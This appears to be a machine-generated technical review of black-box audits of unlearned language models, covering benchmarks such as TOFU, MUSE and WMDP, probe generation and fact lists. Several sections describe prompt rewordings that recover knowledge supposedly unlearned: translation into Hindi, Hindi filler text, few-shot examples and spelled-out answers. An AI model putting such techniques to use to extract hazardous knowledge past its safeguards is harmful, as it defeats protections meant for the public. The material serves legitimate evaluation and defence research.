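# Automatically generated probes for black-box audits of unlearned language models

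## What an unlearning audit tests and what the auditor can see

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its training had never included certain data. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The data to be removed from such a model might be one person's biography, a series of novels or a body of technical papers. An unlearning audit checks whether the change worked. The auditor sends prompts to the altered model, reads the replies and judges whether anyone could still extract the data that unlearning was meant to remove.

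Privacy law was the first motive for unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to honour deletion requests, and a model that has memorised someone's details can repeat them to strangers. Copyright holders have a similar complaint, and Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, point to lawsuits against GitHub and OpenAI. More recently, developers have turned to unlearning for safety. They usually train models to refuse dangerous questions, but a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the refusals, can still extract the dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that a model without this knowledge cannot reveal it even when a jailbreak succeeds, but this protection depends on unlearning having actually removed the knowledge.

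The sure way to remove data from a model is to delete it from the training corpus and retrain from scratch. This costs too much for a large model, especially since deletion requests keep coming. Lee and colleagues imagine two people who request deletion 31 days apart, each with a 30-day deadline. The developer must fulfill the first request before the second arrives, then repeat the process on the updated model. Developers therefore use approximate methods, which adjust the existing weights (the numbers set by training) at a tiny fraction of the cost of retraining. These methods don't guarantee that the data has been removed, so an audit is needed to check.

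### Knowledge that is gone and knowledge that is only withheld

The *forget set* is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the *retain set* is the data whose influence should stay. A *retrained reference* is a model that went through the same training without the forget set. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, call it the retrained oracle and use it for evaluation only; a developer who could afford one for every request would have no need of unlearning. Lee and colleagues write the ideal as

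$$m(f_{\text{unlearn}}, D) \approx m(f_{\text{retrain}}, D)$$

for any text collection $D$ and any measure $m$: whatever one measures, the unlearned model and the retrained reference should come out alike. *Residual knowledge* is forget-set knowledge that someone can still recover from the model after unlearning.

A model can stop giving an answer while still retaining the information. Suppose a user asks an unlearned model which genre a certain novelist writes in, and it replies "I don't know". The weights may no longer connect the novelist with the genre, or the developer may only have trained the model to give that reply to that question, and the user can't tell which from the reply alone.

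*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels of unlearning. At the lowest level, the model's outputs change but the knowledge stays in its parameters, and a hostile prompt can recover it. The survey puts most gradient-based methods here. At the middle level, the internal traces are weaker but still present. The model behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set only at the highest level. Some researchers would reserve the word "unlearning" for that level. *Position* (2026), a paper against the word's overuse, separates unlearning from methods that confuse the model on chosen topics, overwrite one answer with another or teach it to refuse. *SoK* (2025) defends suppressing the output as the more realistic aim, because true removal often means modifying every parameter, which scales badly and may damage the model.

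Suppression that withstood every prompt would be nearly as good as removal if users could reach the model only through the developer's interface, but not if they could download the weights and inspect or retrain them. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to worry that training can hide an answer without removing it. How much of the answer shows in the output depends on the decoder, the last part of the network, which turns internal states into tokens, while how much remains in those states depends on the rest of the network. Training that makes the decoder less sensitive to the states can therefore keep the answer out of the output and leave the states as informative as before. Li and colleagues report a more encouraging experiment, in which a linear classifier applied to the activations of a model they had unlearned did only slightly better than chance on the hazardous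 questions. But their method alters activations directly, so the result is weak evidence about methods that work on the output, and a linear classifier would miss information that only a nonlinear one could extract.

### What the auditor may hold

Inspecting activations requires *white-box access*, meaning access to the model's weights and internal states. Most outside auditors have *black-box access*, meaning they see only the model's outputs. It matters a great deal whether those outputs include token probabilities or only the text of the replies.

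An auditor who sees only the model's replies can ask questions, supply the opening words of a passage to see whether the model continues it, and repeat a prompt to see how often an answer appears. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) studies an attacker with the same access, who asks plain questions in various forms without using an optimiser or doctored prompts. The paper rates this attacker as very weak but finds that unlearning methods still perform poorly against it.

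Token probabilities show what the replies hide. A model may begin to answer wrongly and yet give the right answer the same probability as before, which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, call an illusion of forgetting. To catch it they compute a *truth ratio*. For a question $q$, take a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of five wrong answers in the same style:

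$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents correct for the length of each answer. If the wrong answers average 0.12 and the right one gets 0.6, the ratio is 0.2, and the model still gives the right answer a much higher probability. A ratio near 1 means it gives right and wrong answers about the same probability. To calculate the ratio, the auditor needs the probability of answers they supply, so access to only the probabilities of the tokens the model generates is not enough.

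The same access permits *membership inference*, a test of whether a given text was in the training data. Models tend to assign higher probability, and so lower loss, to text they trained on. Lee and colleagues compare the loss on the forget set with the loss on similar text that the model never trained on. They count unlearning as a failure if the forget-set loss stays too low or becomes so unusually high that it reveals the deletion. The second failure can be as damaging as the first for a patient whose medical record a hospital's model has unlearned.

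The forget set gives the auditor both the questions and the answers. Without it, the auditor must guess what the developer removed and find the correct answers elsewhere, which is feasible for a published novel but often impossible for a private record.

The model as it stood before unlearning shows what there was to forget. When Maini and colleagues trained two models on the same invented biographies, one reached a score of 0.98 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference answers, and the other only 0.87. An auditor who skips this check may credit unlearning with removing facts that the model never learned. A developer who holds both versions, with their probabilities, can also measure the change directly. Tiwary and colleagues average, over the tokens of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the drop in log-probability from the original model $\theta_0$ to the unlearned model $\theta_u$:

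$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \left[\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_u}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

A large gap on the requested data and a gap near zero on the retained data are evidence that the developer changed the model where it promised to, but a differently worded question could still extract the requested data.

Finally, a retrained reference model shows which answers a model would produce without the data, including lucky guesses. Maini and colleagues also use token probabilities to compare the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models. They apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and call the p-value *forget quality*. Few auditors of a commercial model will have such a reference. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that full retraining is generally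 infeasible and that outsiders cannot access the proprietary training data.

### Three benchmarks

Researchers avoid this last difficulty by building test cases in which they control the data. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs for each. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the biographies from preset attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and the parents' professions. A researcher first fine-tunes a model (trains it a little further) on all 4,000 pairs, then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them, which correspond to 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the model could have learned about these authors only through fine-tuning, a retrained reference takes just one more round of fine-tuning on the remaining authors. TOFU is less realistic than an audit involving real people, because information about them is scattered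 across documents and the auditor has no ready-made list of questions.

MUSE, the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, uses real text. The forget set is BBC articles (about 0.8 million tokens) in the news part and the Harry Potter series (about 1.1 million tokens) in the books part. GPT-4 wrote the questions from excerpts, and each answer had to appear word for word in the excerpt. Lee and colleagues judge a method by six criteria. The data owner wants no verbatim copying, no answers about the content and no sign that the text was ever in the training data. The company running the model wants to preserve the model's other abilities, even after large removals and after many in a row. In the books part, the retain set comes from a Harry Potter fan wiki, so a model may legitimately know much of the plot, and a fact about Hogwarts that an auditor extracts may not have come from the novels.

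WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 3,668 four-choice questions on hazardous subjects, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down as 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. To avoid publishing dangerous knowledge itself, Li and colleagues chose questions about its precursors or components. Random guessing gets about 25% of them right. Li and colleagues take as the model's answer whichever of the letters A to D has the highest score in its output layer. An auditor who sees only the model's replies has to ask for a letter and can't see how the four scores compare.

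Here the forget set consists of biology papers and code repositories, while the test is a separate set of questions. Developers unlearn without using the questions and hope that the effect carries over to them. The knowledge comes from the model's original training, so a retrained reference would require a new pretraining run.

### The unlearning methods in brief

The same few methods recur in studies on these benchmarks. The summaries below of gradient ascent, GradDiff and "I don't know" training follow Maini and colleagues. Those of the preference methods follow *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), and the summary of RMU follows *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

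| Method | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Runs training backwards on the forget set, making its correct answers less likely |
| GradDiff (gradient difference) | Combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set |
| NPO (negative preference optimisation) | Treats forget-set answers as unwanted and lowers their likelihood relative to a reference model |
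| SimNPO | Uses a simplified NPO objective that adjusts for answer length |
| AltPO (alternate preference optimisation) | Penalises the forget-set answer and rewards a plausible substitute |
| RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) | Pushes internal representations of forget-set text towards random vectors and holds those of retain-set text near the original |
| "I don't know" training | Trains the model to answer forget-set questions with one of many versions of that sentence, alongside ordinary training on the retain set |

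An auditor should know which unlearning method the developer used, because the method affects how the model replies. Maini and colleagues saw models produce gibberish after two passes of unlearning. AltPO is designed to produce fluent, confident wrong answers, and "I don't know" training produces a polite refusal. None of these replies leaks the fact, but a different prompt might still extract it.

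### The steps of an audit

Carmen Montenegro, one of TOFU's invented authors, writes historical fiction. Suppose a developer has trained a model to unlearn her, and an auditor has her 20 question-answer pairs and can observe the model only through its replies.

1. The auditor lists the facts to test. Her genre is one; the other pairs yield more, and a long answer may contain several.

2. A language model writes *probes*, each a single prompt that tests one fact. A *paraphrase probe* puts the original question in other words: "What kind of books is Carmen Montenegro known for?" An *indirect probe* takes another route, for instance a sentence to complete: "Carmen Montenegro's novels belong to the genre of". Variety matters because a model that fails the benchmark's own question may still answer another, as Gupta and colleagues found.

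3. A second language model, the *judge*, gives each reply a *leakage score* from 0 to 1 for how much of the forgotten answer it reveals. "Historical fiction" earns a 1 and "romance" a 0; "stories set in the past" falls somewhere between. If a retrained reference exists, it gets the same probes.

4. Where the first probes fail, the auditor turns to *adaptive search*, in which earlier replies decide what to try next. A reply that mentions "earlier centuries" suggests a follow-up about period settings.

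5. The auditor measures *coverage*, the share of a defined space that the probes have tested, such as all combinations of Montenegro's facts with the question types. A *discovery curve* plots the number of distinct leaking facts against the number of probes spent.

6. With the money or queries that remain, the auditor chooses between untested facts and further attempts on stubborn ones.

7. The report states what leaked, under which access and by which count. Many studies give an *attack success rate*, the share of tested items that leaked, but the items differ. Gupta and colleagues count replies with a leakage score above 0.2; another auditor might count facts. Say the audit covers 20 facts about Montenegro with 200 probes, and ten replies leak. By replies the rate is 5%. If all ten concern her genre, the rate by facts is also 5%, but if each concerns a different fact it is 50%.

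## Why a fixed set of questions misses remaining knowledge

Benchmarks such as TOFU, MUSE and WMDP use the same questions for every model, which makes unlearning methods easy to compare. But a model can do well on them and still have the knowledge it was meant to unlearn. The set may be too small to catch a rare leak, the developer may have trained or tuned the model on the questions, or the knowledge may come out only in response to forms of question that the set doesn't include. Auditors need to distinguish these causes because they call for different remedies. Adding questions of the same kind will help catch a rare leak, but it won't reveal knowledge that comes out only when the question takes a different form.

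### Too few questions

Suppose that a share $p$ of all the questions one could ask about the forget set would leak. One question drawn at random misses with probability $1-p$, and $n$ questions drawn independently all miss with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 5% of the possible questions about Carmen Montenegro get the model to reveal remaining knowledge, an audit that asks 20 questions drawn this way has a probability of $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ of finding none.

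Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Audit Dataset Generation for LLM Unlearning via Knowledge Graph Traversal*, provide the figures to try this on a real benchmark. They compared MUSE's 100 questions with 111,855 new ones on models that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels. A language model wrote the new questions from facts extracted from the books. They counted an exact leak when the reply contained the whole reference answer.

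| Model | Exact leaks on MUSE's 100 questions | Exact leaks on 111,855 generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 25 | 4,729 (4.2%) |
| Task vector (subtracts the weight change that extra training on the forget set produces) | 25 | 4,700 (4.2%) |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain set | 6 | 3,490 (3.1%) |
| NPO, with the same penalty | 4 | 3,447 (3.1%) |
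| NPO, with ordinary training on the retain set | 0 | 1,435 (1.3%) |

The last model's leak rate on the generated questions is 1.28% (1,435 out of 111,855), although it looks clean on the benchmark's questions. A set of 100 questions with that leak rate would show no exact leak about 28% of the time, since $(1-0.0128)^{100} \approx 0.275$. An audit would need 232 such questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

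This calculation assumes that both sets of questions come from the same pool, which the first row of the table makes doubtful. Before unlearning, the model gave the full answer to 25% of MUSE's questions but to only 4.2% of the generated ones, so MUSE's were much easier for it. The last method removed 70% of the exact leaks on the generated questions. The same reduction on MUSE's questions would have left seven or eight leaks, and the chance of seeing none would have been well under one in a thousand. The random choice of questions may therefore explain less of MUSE's zero result than the formula suggests. The two methods with the penalty also removed a smaller share of the leaks on the generated questions (about a quarter) than on MUSE's (about four fifths). Whatever the reason, MUSE's questions made unlearning look more thorough than the larger set did, even for methods where they revealed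 some leaks.

The zero also depends on what counts as a leak. Jiang and colleagues also used a classifier to judge whether each reply meant the same as the reference answer. By that criterion, the same model leaked on 34 of MUSE's 100 questions. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) offers a possible explanation: NPO-type methods move probability from the forgotten text to semantically related text, so a model may stop giving an answer in the original words but still give it in others. But the classifier found only 15 leaks before unlearning, and unlearning is unlikely to have taught the model more about Harry Potter, so some of the 34 are probably classifier errors.

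The raw totals also need careful interpretation. On MUSE's news articles, Jiang and colleagues found 4,688 exact leaks before unlearning where the benchmark had found 33, which they describe as a 142-fold increase in detection power. But they asked nearly 700 times as many questions, and their leak rate was lower, at 6.7% against 33%. They also had no retrained reference model, so they couldn't tell how many of the answers were lucky guesses.

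### Fitting to the test

In TOFU, developers train a model to forget the same question-answer pairs they use to test it. WMDP keeps its questions separate from the text used for unlearning, but a developer can run the questions after every attempt and keep the version with the lowest score. In both cases, a good result may mean only that the model responds to these particular questions as the developer wanted.

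In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that the benchmarks' design encourages this kind of fitting, and acknowledge that others had already called the benchmarks incomplete. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% judged a method by one set of questions about the forgotten material and another about the retained material. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers. They then made small changes to the benchmarks, of a kind that an ordinary user might make, without using an optimiser, translation or strings of meaningless characters.

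Their simplest demonstration involved no unlearning. A filter searched each question and reply for the full name of a forgotten TOFU author and, if it found one, replaced the reply with an apology. It blocked every question about the forgotten authors in the 1% and 5% versions of the task and 99.7% of them in the 10% version, where it missed one question-and-answer pair that gave only a surname. It changed none of the retained answers. These results are close to perfect by the benchmark's scores, but the filter removed no knowledge from the model. If a question identified Montenegro by her birthplace and the reply didn't name her, the filter would block neither.

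ECO (embedding-corrupted prompts), a published method, had a similar weakness. It uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten material and distorts the model's internal representation of those prompts. For the WMDP benchmark, the first version of ECO trained its classifier on the benchmark's questions instead of the forget-set documents. The testing software put a line naming the subject above each question, and the names of retained subjects tended to contain the word "college", while those of hazardous subjects did not. The classifier had learned to rely on that word. When Thaker and colleagues deleted the line, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing.

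They also trained a classifier of their own, which recognised WMDP's questions only when it had been trained on some of them. When they trained it on WMDP's documents, it did no better than chance. When they trained it on half of the questions, it brought accuracy on the other half of the biology questions down to 31.7%, about as low as RMU's 31.2%.

In two further experiments they mixed forgotten and retained material. The first joined a TOFU question about a forgotten author to one about a retained author. A retrained reference model invents an answer to the question about the forgotten author and gets the other right. A model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either, while ECO, in the example they print, answered both correctly, revealing the forgotten author's name. The second experiment, for WMDP, replaced one wrong option in harmless multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2",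 a term common in the forget-set papers. The original model generally did better after the change, but the RMU model's accuracy dropped by 28%, to near chance.

These last two experiments mostly measure damage to retained knowledge, not how often forgotten knowledge comes back. But they suggest that some methods react to a name or a keyword, and such a method may well fail on a question about the same fact that leaves out that name or keyword.

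A later paper, *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, supports this suspicion with tests of unlearning on 200 real, well-known people. Training Llama 3 to say "I don't know" lowered the probability of the correct answer to plain questions by 58% for the people it was meant to forget, but also by 48% on the retain set. On multiple-choice questions, both drops were below 6%. The model seems to have learned to refuse questions in a certain format, and to do so only slightly more for the people it was meant to forget.

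### Dependence on the form of the question

The same paper has a cleaner test that keeps the question the same and changes only the form of the answer. When the model had to spell out its answer character by character, it could not use the tokens that training had suppressed. Gradient ascent on Llama 3 reduced the probability of the right answer by 42% for plain answers but only 15% for spelled-out ones. On Mistral, the probability for spelled-out answers fell by 55%, but it also fell by 42% on the retain set, so most of the drop was general damage rather than unlearning.

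Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) ran one of the first black-box tests of this in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* They applied RMU and LLMU, a variant of gradient ascent that keeps the model close to the original on ordinary text, to two small open models. They then rewrote multiple-choice questions as poems or conversations, replaced the technical terms, translated the questions into eleven languages and put irrelevant text in front of them. In another test, they first showed the model five answered questions on an unrelated subject. For each model, they reported the change that raised accuracy most.

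The increases were as large as 1,750%, but that figure describes a rise from 1.0% to 17.8% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where guessing gets 25%. A score of 1% on a four-choice test means that the model hardly ever names an option. Doshi and Cooper Stickland's choice of checkpoints partly favored such models. For most of their models, they tried successive checkpoints until one scored below 20% on the benchmark without losing too much general ability. A model that knew nothing but still picked a letter would usually score around 25% and fail that requirement.

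Another of their results does exceed chance. Translating the biology questions into Hindi raised the accuracy of Llama 3 unlearned with LLMU from 3.0% to 37.4%. They also report accuracy on only the questions the model answered, which implies that it answered about 5% of the original questions and about 77% of the translated ones. Its answers were right 59% of the time before translation and 49% after. So translation raised the score mainly by getting the model to answer. The answers showed that the model still knew a good deal of biology, which the original benchmark missed because the model rarely answered.

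Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two effects in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They tested eight unlearning methods on models from three families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3), again with WMDP's biology questions and much the same rewordings. They used another language model to write the rewordings. When a model gave something other than a letter from A to D, they gave it the 25% expected from guessing. They also scored the models by the letter with the highest internal score, as Li and colleagues had, and the two measures largely agreed.

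Most rewordings made little difference. The exception was adding a paragraph of Hindi before the question for models unlearned with ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), one of the eight methods. The paragraph was placeholder text unrelated to biology, but it raised the accuracy of the Zephyr model unlearned with ELM from about 30% to 57.3%. The original model scored 66.5%, so the paragraph recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that unlearning had removed. ELM models built on Mistral and Llama 3 reached between 47% and 59%.

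English or Latin filler raised the Zephyr model's score only to about 39%, and translating the question itself into Hindi had no effect. Jang and colleagues don't know why Hindi filler works so well, but they suggest that the way the model splits Hindi into tokens may disrupt the suppression. The benchmark gave no reason to try this prompt, and asking more of its plain questions would have measured ELM's 30% score more precisely without uncovering the 57% reached with Hindi filler.

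### Methods that held up

For the other seven methods, the plain and reworded questions led to roughly the same conclusion. RMU models scored between about 25% and 34% under every rewording, and models unlearned with TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) scored between about 26% and 31%. Jang and colleagues conclude that format problems explain many of the recoveries that earlier studies reported, since a model that is prompted to name a letter scores higher even if it is guessing.

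Three of the seven methods, RMU and the less common PB&J and representation rerouting, withstood the prompts while keeping about as much general ability as the original models. TAR, GradDiff and the other two lost some general ability, and a model that is worse at answering questions in general will also be worse at answering the forbidden ones. An auditor who sees a low score should therefore also test the model on unrelated subjects. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* describes an extreme case in which models appear to have unlearned successfully after gradient ascent, but score close to zero because they no longer produce intelligible sentences.

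RMU's record is good but imperfect. Doshi and Cooper Stickland also used it to make Llama 3 forget biology as a whole, with Wikipedia articles as the forget set. Five answered questions on jurisprudence then raised the model's accuracy on general biology from 13.6% to 37.6%, compared with 69.6% before unlearning. They also tested the Zephyr RMU model released by Li and colleagues, and no rewording of WMDP's biology questions raised its accuracy above 30%. After they trained it briefly on ordinary web text, its accuracy returned to 65.7%, close to the 66.3% it had before unlearning.

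That recovery required either the weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, so it lies outside a black-box audit. An auditor limited to prompts could truthfully report that no rewording they tried drew the knowledge out of the RMU model, but this would not show that the knowledge was gone, because a short round of training on unrelated text brought nearly all of it back.

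## Listing the facts the audit must test

If an auditor only gives the model the opening of each passage in the forget set and checks whether it continues correctly, the audit can miss many facts that the model can still give in answer to questions. Lee and colleagues tried this test on a model that had unlearned BBC articles with NPO and ordinary training on the retain set. Its continuations scored 1.2 out of 100 for word overlap with the real text, compared with 58.4 before unlearning and 20.8 for a retrained reference. But on questions about the same articles it scored 54.6, compared with 63.9 before unlearning and 33.1 for the reference.

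Writing questions from each passage is better, but a passage usually contains several facts, and if a language model writes only one question about it, the auditor is left unsure which facts it skipped. A passage can also mix facts the unlearned model should forget with facts it may keep. With a list of separate facts, the auditor can report, for example, that the audit tested 180 of 200 facts and that 12 leaked. A copyright holder will also want the continuation test, since a list of facts doesn't capture an author's wording.

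### How HANKER builds the list

HANKER produced the 111,855 Harry Potter questions discussed above. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) renamed it LUCID in the conference version of their work, *From Chaos to Clarity*. The tool represents each fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School). The triples form a *knowledge graph*, a network in which people, places and things are the nodes and each fact links two of them. The procedure has three steps.

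1. Jiang and colleagues split the text into passages and work out whom or what each pronoun refers to. They then run REBEL-large, a model trained to extract relations, on the forget set and the retain set separately.
2. They delete every forget-set triple that also occurs in the retain set with the same subject, relation and object.
3. For each remaining triple, they give the language model DeepSeek-V3 the triple and its source passage. It writes up to five questions with reference answers. The prompt requires that the passage be enough to answer each question and that only one answer be correct.

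| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Facts extracted from the forget set | 24,763 | 41,123 |
| Facts left after step 2 | 16,912 | 27,254 |
| Questions | 69,609 | 111,855 |
| Accuracy of extracted facts in a manual check | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Agreement of reference answers with the source in the same check | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The manual check covered 100 passages from each corpus. If its results hold for the whole Books list, more than 10,000 of the 27,254 facts are wrong. DeepSeek-V3 can correct some of these errors because it also receives the passage, but about 18,000 questions would still have a reference answer that doesn't match the book. If a model answers one of these questions correctly, the audit may count the fact as forgotten.

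Jiang and colleagues did not measure how many facts the extractor missed. The extractor found about two triples per passage, and events, motives and arguments don't fit easily into triples, so the list probably has large gaps.

The prompt in Jiang and colleagues' preprint has another problem. Its worked example pairs the triple (Lent, religion, Greek Orthodox) with two questions. The first asks which denomination observes Lent in the way the passage describes. The second asks how long Lent lasts, which isn't in the triple. If a model leaks that answer, the audit records the leak under the wrong fact. Step 2 also didn't check whether the length of Lent appears in the retain set. An auditor who uses this method should discard any question that doesn't test the listed fact.

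Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) extract facts from Harry Potter text more carefully in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. They first compile a catalogue of names and merge aliases, so that Lily Evans and Lily Potter count as one person. A language model then extracts relations chapter by chapter, and a second model checks for omissions. Where two relations overlap, such as "sibling of" and "sister of", the researchers keep the more specific one if the text supports it. They also add relations that the extracted facts imply.

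Finally, they test the model before unlearning with multiple-choice questions that include "Unknown" as an option, and keep only the facts it knew. HANKER has no such filter. Its test model could fully answer only a few per cent of the questions even before unlearning, so most of them are of little use for measuring what unlearning removed. An auditor with access to the original model should first test it on the listed facts, using several questions per fact, because a model that fails one wording may succeed with another.

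### Facts that the model may keep

If a fact also appears in the retain set, a retrained reference model could learn it there, so an unlearned model that can still reproduce the fact has not necessarily failed to unlearn. Step 2 removes these facts, which made up about a third of each list.

To measure the effect of shared facts, Jiang and colleagues tested four unlearned models on the News questions with those facts included (126,224 questions) and without them (69,609). Removing them reduced the number of exact leaks by 71% to 73%. Some of that reduction comes from asking 45% fewer questions, but the leak rate also fell, for example from 10.5% to 5.3% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent. If the smaller set is part of the larger one, that model leaked on about 17% of the removed questions, more than three times its rate on the remaining questions.

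Including the shared facts also raised the average scores, by 20% to 26% for word overlap with the reference answers and by 32% to 35% for agreement in meaning. Because these scores measure leakage, the shared facts make unlearning look worse than it is. Jiang and colleagues write at one point that including shared facts leads auditors to overestimate unlearning, which is the opposite of what their figures imply. The four models rank in the same order by exact leaks with or without the shared facts.

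MUSE's questions often concern shared facts. Jiang and colleagues counted a fact as covered if its subject and object both appeared in the benchmark's questions. This may overstate coverage, because the questions may not ask how the two are related. By this count, the Books questions covered 2,922 facts, or 7.1% of the list, but only 473 remained after step 2. The News questions covered 193 facts (0.8%), of which 102 remained. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) also reports overlap between MUSE's forget and retain sets, and attributes a modest loss of retained knowledge during unlearning to shared words and names.

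Exact matching deletes too little when the two texts word a fact differently. A fact about Lily Evans in the novels remains after step 2 if the fan wiki calls her Lily Potter, and the audit then counts a permitted answer as a leak. Exact matching can also delete too much, since the same triple may mean different things in different contexts. For example, two articles may name the same politician as party leader but refer to different years.

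In a privacy audit, removing shared facts can hide the problem the auditor is looking for. If the developer overlooked a second copy of someone's medical record, the record's contents will appear in both sets, and step 2 will remove them from the audit. The auditor should therefore review the removed facts and show them to the person who requested the data deletion.

### The claim of a thousandfold more leaks

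Jiang and colleagues claim to have found about a thousand times as many leaks as MUSE. The claim is based on the classifier that judges agreement in meaning. For the News model before unlearning, this classifier identified 23,605 leaks with HANKER's questions and 19 with MUSE's, a ratio of 1,242. But HANKER used nearly 700 times as many questions, and its leak rate was less than twice as high (33.9% against 19%).

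HANKER's exact-match rate was only about a fifth of MUSE's. These results therefore give no consistent evidence that HANKER's questions extract knowledge better.

The more useful comparison is how much unlearning reduced the leaks on each set. The table gives exact leaks on News. KL regularisation penalises drift from the original model on the retain set.

| Model | MUSE, 100 questions | Change | HANKER, 69,609 questions | Change |
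|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 33 | | 4,688 | |
| Gradient ascent with KL regularisation | 18 | −45% | 3,702 | −21% |
| NPO with KL regularisation | 19 | −42% | 3,780 | −19% |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 27 | −18% | 4,454 | −5% |
| Task vector | 33 | 0% | 4,853 | +4% |

Gradient ascent removed 45% of the leaks on MUSE's questions but only 21% on HANKER's. If it had removed 21% on both, about 26 of MUSE's 33 leaks would have remained instead of 18, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. With the classifier, the reductions were 84% on MUSE's questions and 8% on HANKER's, an even wider gap. So MUSE's questions overstated the effect of unlearning on News, as they had on Books, but by much less than a factor of a thousand.

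HANKER's tests included no retrained reference, so it is still unclear how much knowledge unlearning removed. Lee and colleagues trained one for the same benchmark, and it reached more than half of the original model's score on the News questions. If a retrained reference could also give half of the 4,688 exact answers, unlearning would need to remove only 2,344 of them, and the 986 that gradient ascent removed would be 42% of the target instead of 21%. The same correction would raise the percentage for MUSE, so the gap between the two sets could widen or narrow.

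### Facts from which a deleted one follows

HANKER tests facts one at a time, and *How Well Do LLMs Unlearn Facts?* criticises it for treating knowledge as flat sentences. Someone may be able to work out a deleted fact from others the model still gives. An audit therefore also needs a list of the facts that support each target.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give an example from an invented family. A model has forgotten that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but it still knows that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Wu and colleagues use a rule under which the deleted fact follows from the other two. They call a fact $k$ *deeply unlearned* if

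$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K} \setminus U, \mathcal{R})$$

$\mathcal{K}$ is the set of facts the model knew, $U$ is the set of facts that unlearning removed, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of rules. $\Omega$ contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them under the rules.

One study tested four unlearning methods on a family network with 400 relationships and 48 rules. Even with only one fact to forget, the methods either left enough supporting facts to deduce it or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

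Outside family trees, one fact often supports another without strictly implying it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* therefore has a language model judge the strength of the evidence. For each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the researchers chose 200 known facts from YAGO3-10, a public knowledge graph with over a million triples, built from Wikipedia and related sources. After unlearning, they started from the subject of each target fact and asked the model whether particular relations linked it to nearby entities in the graph, with Yes, No and Unknown as the possible answers. They kept a link if the model answered Yes with enough confidence, then continued from the new entity, following chains of up to three links.

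Confidence here depends on the *entropy* of the three answer probabilities, which is 0 if one answer has all the probability and 1 if two answers share it equally. The researchers accepted links with an entropy of up to 1. Calculating the entropy requires token probabilities. An auditor who sees only replies would have to estimate them by repeating each question and counting the answers.

OpenAI's o4-mini then rated from 0 to 5 how well the links supported the target fact. If $f(G_e, e)$ is the rating for fact $e$ given the links $G_e$ found before unlearning, and $G_e^{\mathcal{A}}$ are the links found afterwards, the effectiveness score is the average over all targets of

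$$\frac{f(G_e, e) - f(G_e^{\mathcal{A}}, e)}{f(G_e, e)}$$

A fall from 5 to 4 gives 0.2. For comparison, the researchers calculated a direct score by showing the judge only the target fact and the model's confidence in it.

In one case, unlearning had left the model uncertain whether B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto (the entropy rose from 0.252 to 1.127). But the model still linked the firm to Brookfield Office Properties and identified that company as the building's owner. The judge inferred the deleted fact from these links, although they only suggest it, because an architect known for work with a property company may not have designed every building the company owns.

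Taking related facts into account lowered the effectiveness score by at least 20% in most of the 40 combinations of model, method and training set-up, and by over 30% in more than half. Some of these percentages mean little because the scores were already close to zero, as when training on random labels lost 74% in one Llama set-up by falling from 0.027 to 0.007. Only two combinations had a direct score above 0.6 and left at least 80% of the answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. Taking related facts into account lowered their scores from 0.702 to 0.534 (24%) and from 0.690 to 0.585 (15%).

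The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 targets. The researchers also read its explanations and found no sign that it had used outside knowledge. But outside knowledge of who designed the building may still raise the judge's rating of weak evidence without appearing in its explanation. An auditor could test for this by having the judge rate false conclusions drawn from the same links, such as one that names a different architect.

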